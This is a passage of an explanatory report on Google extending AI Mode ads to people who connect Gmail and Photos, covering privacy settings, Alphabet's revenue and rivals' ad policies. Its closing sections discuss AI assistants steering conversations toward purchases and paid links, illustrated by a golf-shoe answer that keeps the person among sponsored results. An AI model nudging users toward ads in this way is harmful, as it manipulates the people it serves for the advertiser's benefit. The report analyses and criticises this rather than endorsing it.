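| Disconnect Gmail and Photos from Search | Search looking in those apps from then on | Ads, and data already saved from the apps, which Google may still use for ads | Answers that draw on bookings, receipts or photos |
| Turn off Personalised Recommendations | Results, feeds and AI answers tailored to the person's account | Ads, saved history, and personalisation in other Google services | Tailored results and news feeds |
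| Turn off personalised ads | Ads based on the person's activity | Ads matched to the question, and perhaps to an answer that used email | More relevant ads, for people who like them |
| Turn off Search Services History | Saving of new searches, AI answers and connected data | Ads, and older history until the person deletes it | Picking up old AI Mode conversations, and some tailoring |
| Delete Search Services History | Later use of the deleted records for ads | Ads, the original emails and photos, and probably copies already used for AI training | Past searches and conversations |

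Turning off personalised ads is probably the best choice for somebody who likes the personalised answers but dislikes the ads. AI Mode can still find the hotel booking, and the only drawback is that the ads become less relevant. Google says this switch covers ads based on "activity on sites and apps" and doesn't mention connected data. But Google counts connected data as part of a person's Search history, so the switch should cover that too. It may not stop the harbour cruise ad if Google regards an ad matched to a personalised answer as contextual.

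A person who turns off only Personalised Recommendations could end up with generic search results and personalised ads, the opposite of what most people worried about ads would want. Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* explains at length what the setting changes but never mentions ads. Shah calls this setting the "bigger lever", and it does affect more of Search. In April, Google required the older version of it to be on for connected apps to work, so turning it off should also stop AI Mode from using email.

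People who want to withdraw completely should disconnect their apps before they delete their history. Otherwise, Search can save the same details again the next time they ask a question. Google says that deleting an email from Gmail doesn't delete anything from Search Services History. Choosing "Turn off" rather than "Turn off and delete activity" also leaves the old history in place, and Google can keep using it until its automatic deletion date, if it has one.

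Even deleting data probably can't undo everything. Once Google has used data to train AI models, it keeps that data for up to four years, disconnected from the person's account. Since the data no longer has a name attached, it shouldn't lead to ads for that person, but Google would also have trouble finding it if the person asked for it back.

The Gemini app has its own list of connected apps, under "Personal Intelligence" in its settings, so someone who disconnects Gmail from Search may still have it connected to Gemini. Shah says that Google doesn't use data from apps connected to Gemini for ads, so people could disconnect Gmail from Search and keep asking Gemini about their email. This is a sensible compromise for now, but the separation may not last. Google says in its Photos privacy hub that Gemini may pass information from Photos to other Google services to carry out a request, and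 that those services then follow their own policies. Schenck reported that people will also soon be able to connect the Gemini app to AI Mode. If someone does that after disconnecting Gmail from Search, details from their email might still reach Search through their conversations with Gemini.

A person can also share a photo with Google without connecting an app. If they use Google Lens to look up a picture from their library, the search may become part of their Search history, which Google says it may use for ads.

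## Why Google wants ads in AI Mode, and what its rivals do

Google earns less from a search in AI Mode than from an ordinary one, and AI Mode is growing fast. Keeping ads away from people with connected apps therefore cost Google more as that group grew, which is probably the main reason Google ended this exemption. OpenAI and Microsoft also show ads in their assistants, while Anthropic has said it won't.

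### Search is still growing, but more slowly

MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026) reports that by May 2026 AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users and its query volume had more than doubled every quarter since launch. Doubling every quarter produces a sixteenfold increase in a year, so a product that Google could leave almost free of ads in 2025 had become a large part of Search a year later.

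Alphabet, Google's parent company, published its third-quarter results on 28 October. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts "Search and other" revenue at $63.35 billion, 12% more than in the same quarter of 2025. Growth had sped up until early 2026 but has since slowed. It rose from 10% to 17% through 2025, as Search Engine Journal reported, and reached 19% in the first quarter of 2026, when exchange rates helped. It then fell to 17% in the second quarter, according to Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

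Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that one cause of the slowdown was "the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode". He was comparing AI Mode with traditional search, and presumably meant average ad revenue per search. Google gave no figure for the gap. The remark was a change of tone from 2025, when Schindler said of AI Overviews that "We see monetization at the same rate", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Pichai*.

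Some of the gap resulted from Google's choice of where to show ads. When the quarter ended on 30 September, AI Mode had ads only in the United States, so AI Mode questions in India or Brazil earned no ad revenue. If Schindler was comparing searches worldwide, the gap is weaker evidence than it seems about whether people click on ads in AI answers.

Alphabet's quarterly filing to the US regulator shows where the growth went missing. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that paid clicks on Google's own properties rose 8% on the year, and the average price of a click rose 4%. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 12%, the same as the revenue figure. Over the first nine months of the year, clicks rose 11% and the price again rose 4%. Advertisers were therefore still paying more per click, and the slowdown came from the number of clicks. (The count includes clicks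 in Gmail, Maps and Google Play, so it isn't a pure measure of Search.)

Meanwhile, searches grew at their fastest rate in five years. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, didn't give the rate, but if it was above 8%, people clicked on fewer ads per search than a year earlier.

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the next day, their worst day since the company went public in 2004, according to Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*. AI Mode shouldn't be blamed for all of that, or for the drop in profit. Net income fell 24%, mostly because Alphabet lost money on its shareholdings in other companies after a large gain the year before. Operating income, which leaves those out, rose 30%. Google's cloud business doubled in the same period, which would have reduced search ads' share of Alphabet's revenue even if Search had been doing very well. It therefore doesn't mean much that this share fell below half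 for the first time, though *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026) includes it in a "grim picture".

Google's answer to the gap was to show ads in AI Mode "to more users and more queries". That description fits ads in more countries, on follow-up questions and for people with connected apps, although Google doesn't seem to have mentioned the last of these on the call. The October reversal came nearly two weeks before the share price fell, so the fall can't have caused it. But Google had its own figures by the time of the reversal, and had probably expected the gap for months.

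### What one question earns

Google's ad revenue from a question depends on how often ads appear, how often people click on them, and how much the advertiser pays per click. The table shows how these combine for 1,000 questions. **All the numbers in it are invented** because Google doesn't publish these figures for AI Mode.

| | Ordinary Search | AI Mode with few ads | AI Mode with ads twice as often |
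| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with ads | 250 | 100 | 200 |
| Clicks, at one for every ten of those | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| Price of a click | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Revenue | $50 | $20 | $40 |
| Revenue per question | 5 cents | 2 cents | 4 cents |

In this example, people are as likely to click an ad in AI Mode as in ordinary Search, and advertisers pay the same per click. AI Mode earns less only because fewer of its answers have ads, which is the easiest of the three factors for Google to change. Real AI Mode users may also click less. Schindler called many of their queries "upper funnel", a marketing term for queries from people who are still working out what they want. Someone asking whether an e-bike suits a hilly town isn't ready to click an ad for a particular model.

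Schindler also told investors that most AI Mode queries are "incremental", meaning that people wouldn't otherwise have made those searches on Google, according to Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). Incremental questions can't reduce Google's revenue, however little they earn, but it can lose revenue when AI Mode questions replace ordinary searches. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 questions in the middle column are extra and 400 are replacements. At 2 cents each, the 1,000 questions earn Google $20 in AI Mode, but it loses $20 from ordinary Search (400 times 5 cents), so it gains nothing even though most of the questions are new.

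Schindler's two remarks are therefore compatible, but together they suggest that a sizeable minority of AI Mode questions replace ordinary searches. Otherwise it's hard to see how AI Mode could have held revenue back. He may, however, have meant only that revenue grew more slowly than searches, which would be a much smaller problem. Google also has to pay for the computing. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Revenue Hits 19% Growth* (2026) reports that Google had cut the cost of its core AI responses by more than 30% since the Gemini 3 model, but lower costs don't bring in ad revenue.

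Now suppose that each person with connected apps asks AI Mode 100 questions a month, and that Google shows them no ads. With the same invented rates, Google gives up the following:

| People with connected apps | Lost each month at 2 cents a question | Lost each month at 4 cents a question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| 10 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| 100 million | $200 million | $400 million |

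The amounts in the top row would hardly matter to Alphabet. But $200 million a month is $600 million a quarter, or about one percentage point of Search's annual growth, and investors had just reacted very badly when that growth slowed by five points between the second quarter and the third. The right-hand column matters too, because every step Google takes to earn more from AI Mode, such as showing ads on follow-up questions, also increases the revenue it would lose by leaving anyone out.

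Google hasn't said how many people have connected their apps, so the real cost could be in any of these rows. It was probably growing, because both the feature and the ads were spreading to more countries. People who connect Gmail are also likely to ask more questions than average, including the ones about coats and hotels that advertisers like best.

In this example, most of the revenue also comes from showing ads at all, rather than from personalising them. If email-based personalisation made people 20% more likely to click (another invented figure), revenue per question would rise from 2 cents to 2.4. Google would earn 2 cents of that by showing connected users any ads, and only 0.4 by using what it knows from their email. On these numbers, Google could have solved most of its revenue problem without changing the Gmail rule. The real benefit of personalisation may be larger, particularly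 for vague questions where the email supplies most of the useful detail. But advertisers can already learn a lot from what people type into a search engine, which is why search ads became such a good business.

### What Google executives said about personalisation and Gemini

In a WIRED interview in the spring of 2026, a Google executive called personalisation "the holy grail of Search" and said that Search had "never actually figured it out" until Personal Intelligence arrived. The digest Briefly relays the interview without naming the executive. Those remarks were about more useful answers. The executive called the plans for ads "very nascent" and expected Google to target ads using the context of the query.

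The executive said Google would need to work out "how the targeting of the ads can be consistent with the organic response", meaning the unpaid answer. That remark looks more important now than it did then. When the answer draws on someone's email, consistent targeting would produce ads like the harbour cruise ad in the Seattle example. The remark wasn't a promise to use Gmail for ads, but anyone who thought through its implications could have predicted the October policy.

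Google has been more cautious about the Gemini app. In January, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Axios at Davos that he was surprised OpenAI had moved into advertising so early. He questioned how ads fit with an assistant that people are supposed to trust, and said Google felt no pressure to rush. By the spring, the executive in WIRED would not rule out ads. The app had no ads then, and Google's October announcements were about AI Mode, so the app probably still has none.

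Treating AI Mode and the Gemini app differently on ads makes commercial sense. People expect ads in Search, and Google can lose ad revenue when an AI Mode question replaces a search. A conversation in the Gemini app is less likely to replace a search with ads on it, and Google can sell subscriptions there. But the two products use the same models and increasingly the same personal data, so Hassabis's worry about trust applies equally to AI Mode.

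### What OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic do

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and started in the United States in February. The ads went to adults on the free version and on Go, the cheapest subscription. OpenAI put them below the answer with a label, and said they would not influence what ChatGPT wrote. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans and the versions for businesses had no ads.

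OpenAI said it would choose ads using the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads. People could turn off the personalisation and delete the data used for it. ChatGPT can also connect to outside services, including Gmail, but OpenAI's description of the test didn't list data from those services among the things used to choose ads. That data may still affect ads, for the same reason as at Google. If ChatGPT finds a hotel booking in someone's email and mentions it in a reply, the booking becomes part of a past chat.

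Microsoft has shown ads in its chatbot the longest. It started in 2023, when the product was still called Bing Chat, and has kept them in the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft can use a person's Copilot activity to personalise ads, unless they switch this off in their privacy settings. The version that employers provide to staff has no ads, but it is less clear whether individuals can pay to remove them.

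Anthropic said in February that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It promoted this during the Super Bowl with commercials mocking chatbots that interrupt a conversation to sell something. Because Claude has no ads, memory and connected data can't be used to shape them. Anthropic also said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider, so its commitment isn't a guarantee, though it is much firmer than Google's "right now".

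| Assistant | Ads? | Can memory or connected data shape them? | Does paying remove them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google AI Mode | Yes, in some countries | Yes, since October 2026, for people who connect apps | Apparently not |
| Google Gemini app | Probably none | Not applicable without ads | Not applicable |
| ChatGPT | Yes, on the free and Go plans | Past chats can, unless switched off | Yes, on Plus and above |
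| Microsoft Copilot | Yes, in the consumer version | Past activity can, unless switched off | Unclear for individuals |
| Claude | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The entries for the three rivals are based on what the companies had said by early 2026. OpenAI's in particular may be out of date, because its ads were only a test at the time.

Google is therefore like some of its rivals in showing ads and using personal history to choose them. It stands out because that history can include years of email, most of it written or received with no thought of an assistant, whereas ChatGPT users typed their past chats into ChatGPT itself. Google also doesn't seem to sell an ad-free version of AI Mode, so people who would pay to keep their email out of advertising have to use the settings instead.

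### Free tools and the temptation to steer

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the usual case for ads in his reply to Anthropic's commercials. He said Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wants to reach billions who can't pay for subscriptions. His argument has considerable merit, because AI answers cost money to produce, and a monthly fee that seems small in California is a serious expense in Nigeria or Pakistan, two of the countries where Google has just introduced AI Mode ads. Claude has a free version, but Anthropic gets most of its income from businesses and subscribers and couldn't easily serve a billion people for free.

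The argument is weaker for Google than for OpenAI. Alphabet had an operating income of $40.58 billion in the third quarter, and Google had run AI Mode without ads outside the United States for over a year. It could have afforded to keep ads away from connected users for longer, but not indefinitely if AI Mode keeps replacing the searches whose ads pay for it. Alphabet also has large bills to pay. It spent $51.4 billion in the quarter on servers, networking equipment and data centres, and has signed $924.4 billion of purchase commitments for future years.

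But the need for revenue justifies some ads and gives little reason to choose one kind over another. Google could fund free answers with ads matched to the question, as it funded ordinary Search for years, without using people's email. To justify the October policy by the need for revenue, Google would have to show that it would need to charge for the service without the extra income from connected data, and nothing in Alphabet's results suggests that.

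In its announcement, Anthropic argued against ads using the example of someone who tells an assistant that they are sleeping badly. An assistant without ads would explore likely causes, such as stress or habits, while one that depends on ads would also have a reason to consider whether it could sell something. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this argument, and subscriptions create temptations of their own, such as making people feel they can't manage without the product. The point about incentives still holds, because Google earns more if conversations turn towards things people can buy and if they click on paid links, whether or not that is what they needed.

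MediaPost quotes Reed Donaldson, a manager at the marketing company QuinStreet, defending the ads. He pointed out that Google pushes irrelevant ads and bad products down the list, and he couldn't see why people hated the new ads, since "Ads are everywhere!" He was responding to Juozas Kaziukenas, a New York entrepreneur who had asked AI Mode about coffee makers in May and found a sponsored one in the middle of the recommendations, three months before Shopping carousels appeared inside answers. Donaldson is right that Google has good reason to keep its ads relevant, but relevance isn't enough, because twenty coffee makers may be relevant to a question from someone who wants to know which one to buy.

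An answer can move people towards ads even if everything in it is true. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads* (Rijo, 2026) describes an answer about golf shoes from November. It ended by asking the person about sizes, widths and spikes, and was followed by four sponsored shoes under a heading written in the assistant's voice. The source cards led to entries in Google's product database instead of to shops or reviewers, and opening one brought up a panel with more sponsored stores. Google may have designed all this for convenience, and a good shop assistant would ask about sizes too, but each step kept the person among Google's ads a little longer.

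Google has a lot to lose if people stop trusting AI Mode, and there is no evidence that it has let payment change its unpaid recommendations. I expect any steering toward advertisers to come from many small design decisions, each of which raises revenue in a test and looks harmless by itself.
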